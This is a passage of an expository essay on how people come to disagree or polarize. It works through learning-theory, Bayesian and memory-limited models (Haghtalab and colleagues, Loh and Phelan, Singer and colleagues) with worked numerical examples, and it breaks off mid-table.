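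People with the same prior can reach different conclusions from the same information if they do not know how it came about. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Inertial Updating with General Information*, consider statements such as "scenario A is at least twice as likely as scenario B". Someone who has no idea how likely they were to hear this cannot apply Bayes' rule. In the model, they adopt the belief closest to their old one among those consistent with the statement. Several measures of closeness match Bayes' rule in ordinary cases but give different results in cases like this one, so two people who use different measures can end up with different beliefs. The model does not trace this difference in measures to anything they have experienced.

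Private experience is also a limited explanation of political disagreement, because most political opponents know that they disagree. If people share a common prior, Aumann's theorem implies that they cannot go on disagreeing once their opinions are common knowledge. When Cara hears that Dan now gives the closure a probability of 0.93, she should suspect that he has seen the site make mistakes, and Dan should draw the opposite conclusion about her. The explanation therefore works best for people who do not know what others think, or who do not treat others' opinions as evidence.

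## Why can people who share their experiences still disagree?

Cara and Dan's views on the library would not have moved apart if they had pooled their earlier cases. Pooling helps much less in *Belief polarization in a complex world* (Haghtalab, Jackson and Procaccia, 2021), which describes two people who each learn from an almost even mixture of both people's experiences and still disagree as much as they did at the start.

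Two computer scientists and an economist begin their paper with American opinion about vaccines, which is highly polarized but does not follow the party lines that usually go with different news sources. They look for an explanation that would work even if everyone saw almost the same information.

### Beliefs as rules for prediction

The people in their models learn the way machine-learning theory describes. Each person has seen a training set of past cases, each consisting of a circumstance and its outcome. The person picks the rule from a fixed class that gets the fewest of these cases wrong. This rule is their belief function, and it assigns one definite outcome, rather than a probability, to every circumstance, including those they have never met.

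For example, a doctor might want to know which treatments work. A circumstance is a patient's symptoms and history together with a treatment, such as a 50-year-old smoker with high blood pressure who takes a certain drug. The outcome is what the doctor thinks happened next. Her training set can include her own patients and cases she learns about from colleagues and medical journals. Another doctor will have seen other cases and may have formed a different belief function.

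The error of a belief function is the probability that it gives the wrong outcome for a case drawn at random. The disagreement between two belief functions is the probability that they give different outcomes for a circumstance drawn at random. The VC dimension of a class of belief functions measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of circumstances for which the class can match every possible pattern of outcomes.

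*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) illustrates this kind of learning with a customs official who wants a rule for spotting smugglers. During training, the official searches every traveller thoroughly to learn who is smuggling. Suppose there are 1,000 possible rules, one of them is perfect, and the official will accept any rule that is right about at least 80 per cent of travellers. By the paper's formula, 55 searches are enough for the official to be 98 per cent sure of finding one. A rule that is wrong about more than a fifth of travellers has less than one chance in 200,000 of fitting all 55 searches.

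Two officials who trained separately at the same airport would therefore end up with rules that mostly agree. In Haghtalab and colleagues' framework, the same is true of any people who learn from the same source, provided that some belief function fits the source perfectly and nothing limits how complicated a belief can be. Their second model adds such a limit. In their first, the mixed subjective model, people learn from different sources and then share their experiences.

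### What happens when two people share their records

Suppose Gina and Hugo are doctors who prescribe the same exercise programme for back pain. Both have found that it helps the 70 per cent of their patients who do physical work. The rest have desk jobs, and according to the doctors' records, the programme helps all of Gina's desk workers but none of Hugo's. A simple belief function fits each doctor's records perfectly, but the two functions differ on the 30 per cent of patients with desk jobs.

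They now exchange records, but each ends up with slightly more of their own. A fraction α of each training set comes from the other doctor:

Gina's training set = (1 − α) × Gina's kind of experience + α × Hugo's kind of experience

Hugo's training set = (1 − α) × Hugo's kind of experience + α × Gina's kind of experience

Haghtalab and colleagues' Theorem 1 shows that if people in this position choose the belief functions with the fewest errors, then, given enough records, each person will almost certainly return to something very close to their original belief function. This holds for any α below one half, even 0.49999.

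The table shows what Gina and Hugo can expect to find in training sets of 1,000 records when α is 0.49.

| | Gina's training set | Hugo's training set |
|---|---|---|
| Physical work, programme helped | 700 | 700 |
| Desk job, programme helped | 153 | 147 |
| Desk job, programme did not help | 147 | 153 |

Gina's records now contain opposite outcomes for the same kind of patient, so no belief function can fit them all. She has to predict one outcome for all desk workers. She gets 147 records wrong if she predicts that the programme helps them and 153 if she predicts that it does not, so she keeps her original view. Hugo makes the same calculation and keeps his. The doctors still disagree about 30 per cent of patients, even though their two sources are almost identical, with a total variation distance of only 0.006.

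The argument also works when the doctors disagree about more than one kind of patient. All the records agree wherever the two original functions do. Where the functions differ, a fraction 1 − α of the records in Gina's training set support her original prediction, which is a majority whenever α is below one half. If α were exactly one half, both predictions would fit equally well, and if it were above one half, the doctors would swap views.

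But Gina has very little reason to prefer her own view. In *Polarization Through the Lens of Learning Theory*, an earlier version of the paper, Haghtalab, Jackson and Procaccia (2019) show that a person who switches to a different belief function loses accuracy equal to at least 1 − 2α times the disagreement between the new function and the original one. If Gina adopted Hugo's view completely, she would lose exactly this minimum, which is 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006, or six more mistakes in every 1,000 cases. Almost any other consideration, such as a wish to give patients the same advice as her colleague, could outweigh that loss.

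Haghtalab and colleagues call a situation polarizing if people's disagreement is out of proportion to the difference between their sources. By that definition, Gina and Hugo are polarized. But they disagreed about 30 per cent of patients both before and after they shared their experiences, so this is persistent disagreement rather than belief polarization.

### Why more records make the split more certain

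In a small training set, chance can easily reverse a majority of 51 to 49. Suppose Gina and Hugo each draw 101 records of desk workers at random from their own mixtures and go with the majority. Each has only a 58 per cent chance of keeping their original view. They disagree about 51 per cent of the time, and in some of those cases they have swapped views. With 10,001 records each, the chance of keeping their original view rises to about 98 per cent, and they disagree 96 per cent of the time.

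Haghtalab and colleagues conclude that people in this model become more likely to polarize as they gain information, for instance through new technology. This holds only if the extra information comes in the same lopsided mixture as before. The effect would disappear if the technology also made the mixture exactly even.

The number of records that guarantees the result grows in proportion to

(VC dimension × ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) ÷ ((1/2 − α)² × ε)

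Here ε is how far the disagreement may fall short of the original, and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. A more flexible class of belief functions requires more records, but the mixture usually has the largest effect. Raising α from 0.4 to 0.49 makes the gap below one half ten times smaller, so the number of records grows a hundredfold. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* proves that the number of examples people need to learn from data with random errors grows in the same way, and that no method can do much better.

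This makes the case of α = 0.49999 less impressive than it sounds. Gina would need about ten billion records of desk workers to have a 98 per cent chance of keeping her view. With as many patients as a doctor could really see, her verdict would be close to a coin toss. She and Hugo would still disagree about half the time if they drew their records separately, but they would always agree if they pooled their records and both used all of them.

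### How similar must their experience be?

The theorem also assumes that both people meet each circumstance equally often. Haghtalab and colleagues give an example in which this assumption fails completely. An expert in chemistry and an expert in linguistics have no experience in each other's subject, so if they share what they know, each adopts the other's views on it.

Much smaller differences can have the same effect when people share almost everything. Suppose desk workers make up 31.5 per cent of Gina's patients and 30 per cent of Hugo's, and α is still 0.49. Hugo can expect a training set of 1,000 records to include about 153 of his own records of desk workers and 154 of Gina's. He therefore adopts her view, she keeps it, and the disagreement ends. It would persist only if neither doctor saw desk workers more than about 4 per cent more often than the other.

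If α were 0.3, the disagreement would persist unless one of them saw desk workers more than 2.3 times as often. The result is therefore quite robust when people share a modest part of their experience, but their disagreement is then not very surprising. It is surprising when they share nearly all of their experience, but then the result holds only if they are almost equally familiar with every disputed kind of case.

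### What does it mean to record different outcomes?

Gina and Hugo have recorded opposite outcomes for the same kind of patient, and the model does not explain how this happened. Haghtalab and colleagues say only that people's views are subjective and reflect their different histories and perspectives. Whether the doctors are right to keep disagreeing depends on why their records differ.

Their patients might differ. Perhaps Gina's desk workers can exercise at lunchtime and Hugo's cannot. Both sets of records would then be accurate but leave out something important about the patients' circumstances. If the doctors added each patient's working hours, a single belief function would fit all the records, and both doctors could adopt it. They cannot do this in the model, because the list of features is fixed and a record does not show who made it.

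Alternatively, the doctors might measure success differently. Suppose the programme brings relief that does not last, and Gina telephones her patients after two weeks while Hugo telephones his after six months. Gina would record that the programme helped and Hugo that it did not, and both would be correct because they measured relief at different times. They would do better to discuss what they mean by "helped" than to exchange more records.

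One of them might also be wrong. Hugo may have misjudged every desk worker he has treated. Gina would then be right to keep her view, but Hugo would have no good reason to keep his. Counting their records would not reveal who was mistaken, because records that repeat the same mistake are not independent evidence.

Angluin and Laird studied a learner whose examples are sometimes wrong, with each error occurring independently and at random. They proved that, given enough examples, the rule with the fewest mismatches will be close to the truth, as long as each example has less than a 50 per cent chance of being wrong. Theorem 1 uses much the same mathematics, with each doctor treating the other's records as errors. But Angluin and Laird's learner has a good reason to trust the majority, because it knows that errors are random and affect fewer than half the examples, whereas Gina's records are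 in the majority only because she kept more of them than she took from Hugo.

Finally, an outcome might be a value judgment rather than a matter of fact. In the 2019 version, Haghtalab and colleagues say that it represents "the appropriate action or opinion". Two people could agree on everything that happened to a patient and still disagree about whether the treatment was worth the trouble. Each would learn what the other values from their shared records, but it is not obvious that this should change either person's mind.

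### Verdicts and probabilities

Theorem 1 relies on people having all-or-nothing beliefs. Suppose Gina and Hugo could give a probability that the programme will help the next desk worker. Before sharing their records, Gina would say 100 per cent and Hugo 0 per cent. Afterwards, she would say 51 per cent and he would say 49. Sharing would remove almost all of their disagreement, but this can't be seen in a belief function that allows only yes or no.

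Haghtalab and colleagues admit that the theorem needs this assumption. They expect a similar result for beliefs that are nearly all-or-nothing, but say it is unclear how the theorem extends to probabilities in general. They defend the assumption by arguing that people find it hard to express probabilities accurately, and that definite predictions are easier to understand and explain. They also think of a belief function as a person's opinion or plan of action for any situation that might arise.

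Psychologists have found some support for this. Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2020), in *Belief digitization*, ran eight studies in which people learned of two possible explanations for something, one more plausible than the other. Participants accepted that the less plausible explanation might be true, but they ignored it when they used the explanations to predict something else, as if the more plausible one were certain.

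In *Intellectual Humility and Probabilistic Belief*, Nelson, McGregor and Lombrozo asked 279 students about 20 of their own beliefs on politics, morality, religion and science. For each belief, the students chose between saying that they believed it was true and that they believed it was true with some probability. On average they chose the second option for 8.7 of the 20, so they regarded more than half of their beliefs as all-or-nothing. However, they were more likely to choose the second option when they were less sure, and when the belief was about science. Gina's belief about desk workers is a scientific one and has a probability of 51 per cent on her evidence, so it is the kind that people are least likely to treat as all-or-nothing.

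People who do make definite predictions may not make them in the way the theorem requires. When people guess a series of random outcomes, they often guess each outcome about as often as it occurs, although they would be right more often if they always guessed the more common one. If Gina and Hugo did this, Gina would predict success for 51 per cent of desk workers and Hugo for 49 per cent. They would give different answers about half the time, but Gina would contradict her own earlier guesses just as often.

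Verdicts matter more than probabilities when people have to act and cannot compromise. A parent must either vaccinate a child or not. If one parent thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that a vaccine does more harm than good, and another thinks the chance is 49 per cent, they may make opposite choices, but only if they consider the two possible mistakes about equally bad. If both think that wrongly refusing the vaccine is twice as bad as wrongly giving it, both will vaccinate. If they think the reverse, both will refuse. Haghtalab and colleagues' measure of error counts every mistake equally, so it leaves out differences in how bad the mistakes are, which would often lead such parents to the same decision.

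When the mistakes are equally bad, neither parent expects to lose much by choosing the other option. Their different choices may still matter to other people, since an outbreak of measles depends on how many children are vaccinated, not on how confident their parents were. Haghtalab and colleagues care about agreement for a similar reason. The two people in their model predict equally well, but people with opposed beliefs will favour different policies, which can lead to political conflict.

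Some of that conflict might disappear if people told each other their probabilities. Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018) quotes a proposal to have opposing political factions compete at forecasting, so that they have to state their opinions as probabilities and track their accuracy. This would help Gina and Hugo, who would discover that they were only two percentage points apart, but it would do less for people like Cara and Dan, whose probabilities are far apart.

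### Why not use Bayes' rule?

Haghtalab and colleagues give several reasons for not treating people as Bayesians. One is that experiments have found that people often fail to update as Bayes' rule requires. They also argue that a Bayesian account, though it can explain almost any pattern of belief, needs increasingly convoluted priors to explain why whole societies stay polarized after repeatedly seeing the same information. This is too strong as a general claim, because Cara and Dan's lasting disagreement needed only a simple, shared prior about the news site.

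Their main objection is that a Bayesian has to begin with a complete list of possibilities and can only adjust their probabilities. But people sometimes come to understand the world in ways they had never considered. Children do this as they grow up, and scientists do it when they abandon one kind of model for another. Someone who learns by fitting belief functions can switch to a new class of functions when the old one stops working, and can apply what they have learned to circumstances they had never imagined.

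The point about new circumstances is weaker than the point about new kinds of theory. A Bayesian whose prior covers all straight-line relationships between exercise and pain can also make predictions for amounts of exercise that nobody has tried. Although people may in principle switch to a new class of functions, nobody does so in Theorem 1, and Gina and Hugo choose from the same fixed class throughout.

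Haghtalab and colleagues point out that a partly Bayesian method gives the same result. If people start with a uniform prior over belief functions and then adopt the function that best explains their records, they will return to their original views. They must allow for mistakes in the records, because otherwise no function could explain a mixture of opposite outcomes.

A full Bayesian who allowed for mistakes in this way could become almost certain. Suppose Gina gives her original view and Hugo's a probability of one half each, and thinks every record of a desk worker has an independent 49 per cent chance of being wrong. Each record that supports her view multiplies her odds by 51/49, and each record that supports Hugo's divides them by the same amount. Out of 10,000 records, she can expect about 5,100 to support her view and 4,900 to support his. Her odds would then be (51/49)²⁰⁰, or about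 3,000 to 1, in favour of her view, while Hugo's would be about 3,000 to 1 in favour of his.

So people who hold probabilities can also end up strongly opposed in this situation, depending on what they think the conflicting records mean. If Gina thinks that desk workers respond differently, she should put the next patient's chances at 51 per cent. If she thinks that they all respond in the same way and that the records contain random errors, she should be nearly certain that her view is correct. But the conflict isn't due to random errors, since all the records on one side came from her and all those on the other came from Hugo. If she looked at who had made each record, she would see two doctors who contradict each other every time, and her 200 extra records would give her no reason to think that she, rather than Hugo, was right.

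Another reason Haghtalab and colleagues prefer belief functions is that Bayes' rule does not naturally account for the effort of learning and using a complicated belief. In their second model, this effort is enough to make people disagree even when they learn from exactly the same source.

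## Why can people who learn from the same source disagree?

Gina and Hugo disagreed because their records of desk workers conflicted. In Haghtalab and colleagues' second model, the complex objective model, records never conflict, because everyone draws cases from the same source and some belief function would predict every outcome correctly. People disagree only because that function is too complicated for them to use.

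Each person chooses the belief function with the lowest total cost:

total cost = share of training cases predicted wrongly + complexity cost

The complexity cost is a penalty for belief functions that track more features of the world. It might rise steadily with each extra feature, or it might be zero up to some limit and prohibitive beyond it. Haghtalab and colleagues describe a case in which an outcome depends about equally on ten features but people can track only seven. One person might have learned from past cases where scientific evidence was useful, and another from cases where knowing the politics was useful. Each then tracks the features that have worked for them, and they may reach very different beliefs about climate change.

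Haghtalab and colleagues justify a limit of this kind by citing Miller's law, which holds that people can keep about seven items in working memory. They also cite a study in which people found a prediction rule with eight or more features as hard to follow as one whose workings they could not see. Both findings are about what people can keep in mind at once, so someone with a written checklist could track many more features.

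### Ten parts and seven checks

Suppose Iris and Jack are mechanics who predict whether used cars will last another year. Half of all cars are sound and will last. Each of the others has one worn part and will break down. Ten parts can wear out, all equally often, so each is the culprit in 5 per cent of cars. Iris and Jack can each remember to check only seven parts, and if they find nothing wrong they predict that the car will last. (Haghtalab and colleagues' own example has the same structure but uses abstract vectors.)

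A mechanic who leaves three parts unchecked is wrong about 15 per cent of cars, whichever three they are. But Iris and Jack disagree about every car whose worn part only one of them checks. The table shows what happens if each picks seven parts at random.

| Parts that both ignore | Chance | Cars they disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 0% |
| 2 | 17% | 10% |
| 1 | 53% | 20% |
| 0 | 29% | 30% |

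On average they disagree about 21 per cent of cars. More generally, if people track a fraction *x* of the features, chosen at random, each is wrong about (1 − *x*)/2 of cases, and two people disagree about *x*(1 − *x*) of them on average. Disagreement peaks at 25 per cent when people track half the features. It is small when they track nearly all the features, and also when they track almost none, because they then make the same default prediction in nearly every case. People who could track only seven features would therefore disagree little about a subject with hundreds of relevant ones.

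Whenever two yes-or-no predictions differ, one of them is wrong, so two people cannot disagree about more cases than the total number of errors they make. Iris and Jack can therefore disagree about at most 30 per cent of cases. People who are nearly always right must nearly always agree, so complexity can cause large disagreements only on questions that people often get wrong.

### Does more experience help?

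Each mechanic ignores the three parts they have seen worn least often, rather than three picked at random. In 1,000 past cars, each part will have been worn about 50 times, but chance might make it 43 for one part and 57 for another. Iris and Jack have seen different cars, so they ignore different parts. After a million cars each, all the counts will be close to 50,000, but three parts must still come last, and any three are as likely as any others. Iris and Jack will still disagree on 21 per cent of cars on average.

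This holds only if the parts are exactly equally important. Suppose the mechanics agree on six parts and must choose between two others for the seventh place, one worn in 5.1 per cent of cars and the other in 4.9 per cent. After 1,000 cars, each mechanic has a 58 per cent chance of choosing the more common fault. After 100,000, the chance is 98 per cent. Haghtalab and colleagues point out that features need not all matter equally, as long as two or more sets of features are equally complex and predict equally well. Even so, exact ties must be rare in practice. The model therefore explains long-lasting disagreements better than ones that no amount of evidence could end.

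Iris and Jack's disagreement is not belief polarization in the strict sense, because they start in agreement and then learn from different cars. With no experience, both would predict that every car will last. If they pooled their cases, they would have the same training set and would choose the same parts unless there was a tie.

### What Theorem 2 proves

Haghtalab and colleagues show in Theorem 2 that two people who learn from the same source can disagree substantially. For some source of cases and some complexity cost, if the two have training sets of the same size, however large, there is at least a 1/4 chance that an optimal belief function for one disagrees with an optimal belief function for the other about more than 1/6 of cases.

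The proof replaces the limit of seven with a penalty for each feature used, set to equal the feature's average benefit. With ten parts, each check prevents a mechanic's mistake on an average of 5 per cent of cars, so its penalty is 0.05. If worn parts turned up in exactly their average proportions, the error rate plus the penalties would total 0.5 for every set of checks. In an actual training set, a part is worth checking only if it was worn in more than 5 per cent of cars. Haghtalab and colleagues put the chance that two people differ over any given feature at one half or more.

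The rest is arithmetic. Let *d* be the number of features and *p* the chance that two people differ over more than a third of them. The average number of features they differ over is at least *d*/2, but it cannot be more than

*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *d*/3

so *p* must be at least 1/4. Each feature they differ over accounts for 1/(2*d*) of cases, so differing over more than a third of the features means disagreeing about more than a sixth of the cases.

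If a part was worn in exactly 5 per cent of a mechanic's cars, checking it and ignoring it are equally good. In the proof, the two people can break such ties in opposite ways. Haghtalab and colleagues say they allow this only to keep the proof simple, and it matters little in large training sets, where exact ties are rare. Two very experienced mechanics would disagree about 25 per cent of cars on average, so the theorem's figures are conservative.

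The exact balance between cost and benefit matters much more. Mechanics with enough experience would all check every part if each check cost 0.04 instead of 0.05, and would all check nothing if it cost 0.06. In either case, they would agree completely.

Unlike Gina and Hugo, Iris and Jack would disagree less if they shared more experience. Their average disagreement would fall from 25 per cent to about 17 per cent if half of the cases in their training sets were the same, and to about 7 per cent if nine tenths were.

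Haghtalab and colleagues also prove a more general result for examples with this structure, covering any complexity penalty that leads people to track some features but not all. If there are *d* features, and *d* is at least three, two people disagree about at least 1/(2*d*) of cases with a probability of at least 5/12. As the number of features grows, this probability approaches 1, but the disagreement may be very small, because the guaranteed minimum is only 5 per cent of cases with ten features and half of one per cent with a hundred.

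### Changing which cases people see

If near-ties between features cause the disagreement, breaking the ties should end it. Suppose a college selects the cars that mechanics train on, lowering the share with a worn clutch, alternator or water pump from 5 per cent each to 4.3 per cent, and raising the share with each of the other seven faults from 5 per cent to 5.3 per cent. Every car is genuine, and the college has replaced only about 2 per cent of them. After Iris and Jack have each trained on 10,000 cars, there is at least a 97 per cent chance that they will both ignore the same three parts and agree about every car.

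Theorem 3 shows that disagreement can always be limited by changing how often people see different cases. Let α be the largest permitted change in these frequencies, adding up all increases and decreases, and let γ be the largest acceptable share of the original cases on which two people disagree. Some change no larger than α will then make two people with enough experience very probably disagree on no more than γ of the original cases. The outcome of each case stays the same. Haghtalab and colleagues suggest that a news agency or a social media company could make such a change by showing some kinds of content slightly more often. The change has to favour some features over others, because showing more of every kind of case in equal measure would leave the ties in place.

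The theorem also guarantees that people's total cost on the original cases will be within 3α of the lowest possible. But total cost includes the effort of using a belief function, so people can have a low total cost and still make many mistakes. The proof works by taking the least accurate belief function among those with nearly the lowest total cost, and showing people more of the cases it gets right until everyone adopts it. This does no harm when the mechanics are limited to seven checks, because checking any seven parts gives an error of 15 per cent. But when each check adds 0.05 to the total cost, no option has a lower total cost than checking nothing. The college would then show more sound cars until no mechanic thought it worth checking anything, and the mechanics would agree about every car but be wrong about half of them.

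In this example the college could persuade everyone to check every part by showing more cars with each of the ten faults. But in one case that Haghtalab and colleagues describe in their 2019 version, no selection can make everyone adopt the perfect belief function. It is as if every car had one of ten faults, and a fault was worth checking for only if at least a tenth of cars had it. Making one fault more common would make another rarer, and people would stop checking for that one.

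People also need a lot of experience for a small change to work. In the college example, 1,000 cars would not be nearly enough. For Theorem 3, the number of cases that is always sufficient grows in proportion to

(VC dimension + ln(1/δ)) ÷ (γ⁴ × α²)

where δ is again the acceptable chance of failure. Theorem 4 gives a lower limit, showing that in the worst case people need a number at least proportional to

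VC dimension × ln(1/γ) ÷ α²

By either formula, halving the change means people need four times as many cases. The formulas differ greatly in how the number of cases depends on γ, the permitted disagreement. Reducing γ from 10 per cent to 5 multiplies the sufficient number by 16, but multiplies the number that Haghtalab and colleagues have proved necessary by only 1.3. They think this gap may be good news, since people might need far fewer cases than Theorem 3 requires.

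The most serious practical difficulty is that the college has to know how the mechanics think. Suppose it believed they could check eight parts and so made only two faults rarer. Iris and Jack would both ignore those two parts, but each would choose a third by chance, and seven times out of eight they would still disagree about 10 per cent of cars. In general, whoever selects the cases must know which belief functions people can choose from, the cost of each, and which have nearly the lowest total cost. Haghtalab and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether a simple procedure could find the right change without all this information. They also assume that everyone has the same costs, which a news agency could not count on. Another difficulty is that whoever selects the cases also decides what everyone will overlook.

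Haghtalab and colleagues also suggest, but do not test, that people may learn which features to track from experience of other subjects. Someone who doubts that the climate is changing might therefore learn more from seeing science succeed in another field than from more data about the climate.

### Do equally good models disagree in practice?

Haghtalab and colleagues say that situations like their example do occur, and they cite an exercise in predicting house prices. Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning*, took 51,808 owner-occupied homes from the 2011 American Housing Survey, with 150 variables describing each home. They divided the homes at random into ten groups and fitted a separate model to each, using the lasso, a method that penalizes complexity and so leaves many variables out. The penalty was the same every time. Each model left out more than half of the variables,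 and which ones it kept varied greatly from group to group.

This shows that chance can decide which features a simplified model uses, but not that the resulting models make different predictions. Many facts about a house are substitutes for one another, so a valuer who counts rooms and another who measures floor area will value most houses much the same. Iris and Jack disagree because their features are not substitutes. Neither of them could learn anything about the alternator from the state of the clutch.

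Machine learning researchers have names for these two possibilities. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses "predictive multiplicity" when models that perform about equally well give different predictions for the same case, and "decision-basis multiplicity" when they give the same prediction but rely on different features. The house-price exercise is evidence of differences in features, but Haghtalab and colleagues need differences in predictions.

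A Rashomon set contains all the models of a given kind that perform about equally well. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines the set as every model whose error is within a chosen tolerance of that of a satisfactory reference model. Haghtalab and colleagues use a similar set in their proof of Theorem 3, but compare total costs instead of errors. If all the belief functions in their set nearly agree, people with enough experience will nearly agree too.

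Some Rashomon sets contain models that disagree. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) cites examples from credit scoring, criminal sentencing and medical diagnosis. For instance, one credit-scoring model might refuse a loan that an equally accurate model would grant.

The disagreement is milder in other cases. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied 17,542 releases from prisons in Catalonia, 39 per cent of which were followed by a return to prison for a new crime. They built simple scoring systems to predict who would reoffend, and found many that were about equally accurate but weighted prisoners' characteristics differently. These systems agreed about individual prisoners considerably more often than they would have in the worst case. Theorem 2 shows only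 that a bad case exists, and these results suggest that a real problem can be much less bad, even when the outcome is hard to predict.

### Learning from the disagreement

When Iris and Jack disagree about a car, the one who predicts a breakdown is always right, because they make mistakes only by missing faults. If both inspected every car and trusted whoever found a fault, they would miss only faults in the parts that neither checks. Their error would fall from 15 per cent to 4.5 per cent on average.

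Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) prove in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that two people who agree on the data can correct their probability forecasts until they nearly agree. If their forecasts differ widely, there is a large group of cases for which one person's forecasts are clearly higher than the other's. The two forecasts imply different averages for that group, so at least one must be wrong. They can check how often the event happened in the group, correct any forecasts that were wrong, and repeat this with another such group. Each correction makes someone's forecasts more accurate, so the process cannot go on for long, and it stops only when the forecasts nearly agree.

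Haghighat and colleagues used a version of this procedure on several real datasets. It often reduced disagreement almost to zero, and the models' accuracy remained competitive. It cannot correct mistakes that all the models share, just as Iris and Jack would never learn about a part that neither of them checks. Roth and colleagues likewise promise agreement, but they don't promise that the agreed answer will be true.

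They conclude that equally accurate models can go on disagreeing widely only if something restricts which models people may use. Otherwise, people can use the disagreement to build a better model. A penalty for complexity is one such restriction. After comparing results with Jack, Iris might know that she should check all ten parts but be unable to remember them. She could still ask Jack to look at the car, and neither of them would have to learn a more complicated rule. Haghtalab and colleagues' model leaves out such cooperation because each person has to predict alone.

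Disagreement also depends on how much people would gain from a more complicated rule. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, consider models that predict numbers, and measure both errors and disagreement by the average squared difference. For any two models,

disagreement = 2 × (error of one + error of the other − 2 × error of their average)

If Iris and Jack score 1 for "will last" and 0 for "will break down", each has an error of 0.15. Their average has an error of 0.0975, and the formula gives their disagreement of 0.21. The average's error is always lower than the mean of the two models' errors by a quarter of their disagreement. If two models are equally accurate, as Iris and Jack are, their average is therefore more accurate than either, and the gain grows with their disagreement.

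Eaton and colleagues apply this to decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of questions. The average of two trees is also a tree, at most twice as deep. If doubling the depth would hardly improve the predictions, averaging two of the best trees cannot improve them much either, so those trees must already nearly agree. This is true even if both are often wrong. Iris and Jack can disagree so much because three more checks would remove all their mistakes. If political opponents disagree for the same reason, they should be able to predict much better by taking a few more things into account. If taking more into account would help little, complexity is a less likely explanation for a large disagreement.

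### Judging each question separately

People can also simplify by considering every relevant question but ignoring how the answers are connected. Loh and Phelan (2018), in *Dimensionality and Disagreement*, imagine a liberal and a conservative watching the news under a conservative government. Several reports say that the country is getting weaker. The country may be getting weaker and the media truthful, or the country may be strong and the media biased. A full Bayesian would keep a probability for every combination of answers, but the people in the model keep only one for each question and treat the questions as independent.

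Suppose Kim and Leo own a bakery with two bakers, one older and one younger. Each baker makes one tray of bread a night. A skilled baker's tray turns out well 80 per cent of the time, and a careless baker's 20 per cent. The owners find out only how many trays turned out well. Kim starts with a probability of 0.6 that the older baker is skilled and 0.4 that the younger one is, and Leo starts with the reverse. The table shows how their beliefs about the older baker change if exactly one tray turns out well each night, and how full Bayesians' beliefs would change from the same starting points.

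| Nights with one good tray | Kim | Full Bayesian who starts like Kim | Leo | Full Bayesian who starts like Leo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.31 |

After the first night, Kim rightly thinks that the good tray was probably the older baker's, and her new probability is the one Bayes' rule gives. She should also have learned that if the older baker is careless, the younger one is probably skilled, but she does not remember this connection. On the second night, she uses her strengthened opinion of the older baker to decide whose tray turned out well, then counts the answer as further support for that opinion. Lord, Ross and Lepper criticized the students in their study for much the same mistake.

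The full Bayesians also move apart, but they stop at 0.69 and 0.31. They become sure that exactly one baker is skilled and recognize that they can never learn which one by counting trays. If the two bakers' success rates differed slightly, a full Bayesian would eventually learn from the counts which one was skilled. Loh and Phelan prove that someone who judges each question separately may still become certain of the wrong answer.

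This does not happen with every kind of evidence. If both bakers are skilled, nights with two good trays are common, and these raise both owners' opinions of both bakers. If both are careless, nights with no good trays are common, and these lower both owners' opinions. Loh and Phelan show that in these cases Kim and Leo learn the truth whatever they believed at first. They get stuck when exactly one baker is skilled, because correcting a mistake then means changing their minds about both bakers at once. If Kim changed her mind about only one, she would believe that both were skilled or both careless, which would explain the trays worse than her mistaken view does.

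Kim and Leo polarize in the strict sense, since they see the same evidence and disagree more as it accumulates. This happens only if they disagree at the start, and the model does not explain that initial disagreement. Iris and Jack did not have to disagree at the start, but they had to learn from different cars.

Loh and Phelan suggest that people would be less likely to go wrong if they waited for several observations and interpreted them together. Separate evidence about each question would also help. Kim and Leo would have such evidence if each baker labelled their tray. But Loh and Phelan warn that economists could still disagree after a handful of well-designed studies if most of their other evidence fitted more than one interpretation.

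## Why can a group that shares its arguments split in two?

Kim and Leo counted the same trays of bread, but neither told the other what they were thinking. In the model built by Singer and colleagues, people share their reasons. Everyone hears every argument, agrees on how strong each one is, and believes whatever their arguments support. The group still splits into two opposed camps if its members have limited memories and choose what to forget in a particular way.

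### Fifty people and 500 reasons

The group is discussing one claim, such as that a defendant is guilty. Five hundred reasons bear on the claim, each equally likely to count for or against it. Their strengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so about 63 per cent are weaker than 1 and only 5 per cent are stronger than 3. In a murder trial, a weak reason might be that the accused has the same hair colour as the killer. A strong one might be that the stab wound is at an awkward angle although the accused is an experienced knife fighter, which suggests that somebody else did it.

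Each of the 50 people starts with a few reasons picked at random. What they believe depends only on the reasons they currently hold:

balance = total strength of reasons for the claim − total strength of reasons against it

A person believes the claim if their balance is positive and rejects it if their balance is negative, and the size of the balance is the strength of the belief. At each step, one randomly chosen person states one of their reasons, also chosen at random, and everyone who lacks that reason adds it to their own. In some simulations, people learn only from this discussion. In others, each person also receives a random reason from the outside world at every step, and different people may receive different reasons. A juror, for example, might notice a copy of the murder weapon in a shop window.

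Singer and colleagues compare people who remember everything with people who can hold only seven reasons and have to forget one when an eighth arrives. Some forget a reason at random. Others use weight-minded forgetting and drop the weakest of the eight, whichever side it supports. Those who use coherence-minded forgetting add up all eight reasons to see which side the total favours, then drop the weakest reason against that side. If all eight favour the same side, they drop the weakest.

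### Two jurors with room for three reasons

A smaller example shows how coherence-minded forgetting drives people apart. Mona and Nick are jurors who can each remember three reasons. Reasons to think the accused guilty have positive numbers, and reasons to think him innocent have negative numbers. They both hear one witness give a reason for guilt (1.5), then another give a reason for innocence (−1.5).

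| | Mona's reasons | Mona's balance | Nick's reasons | Nick's balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
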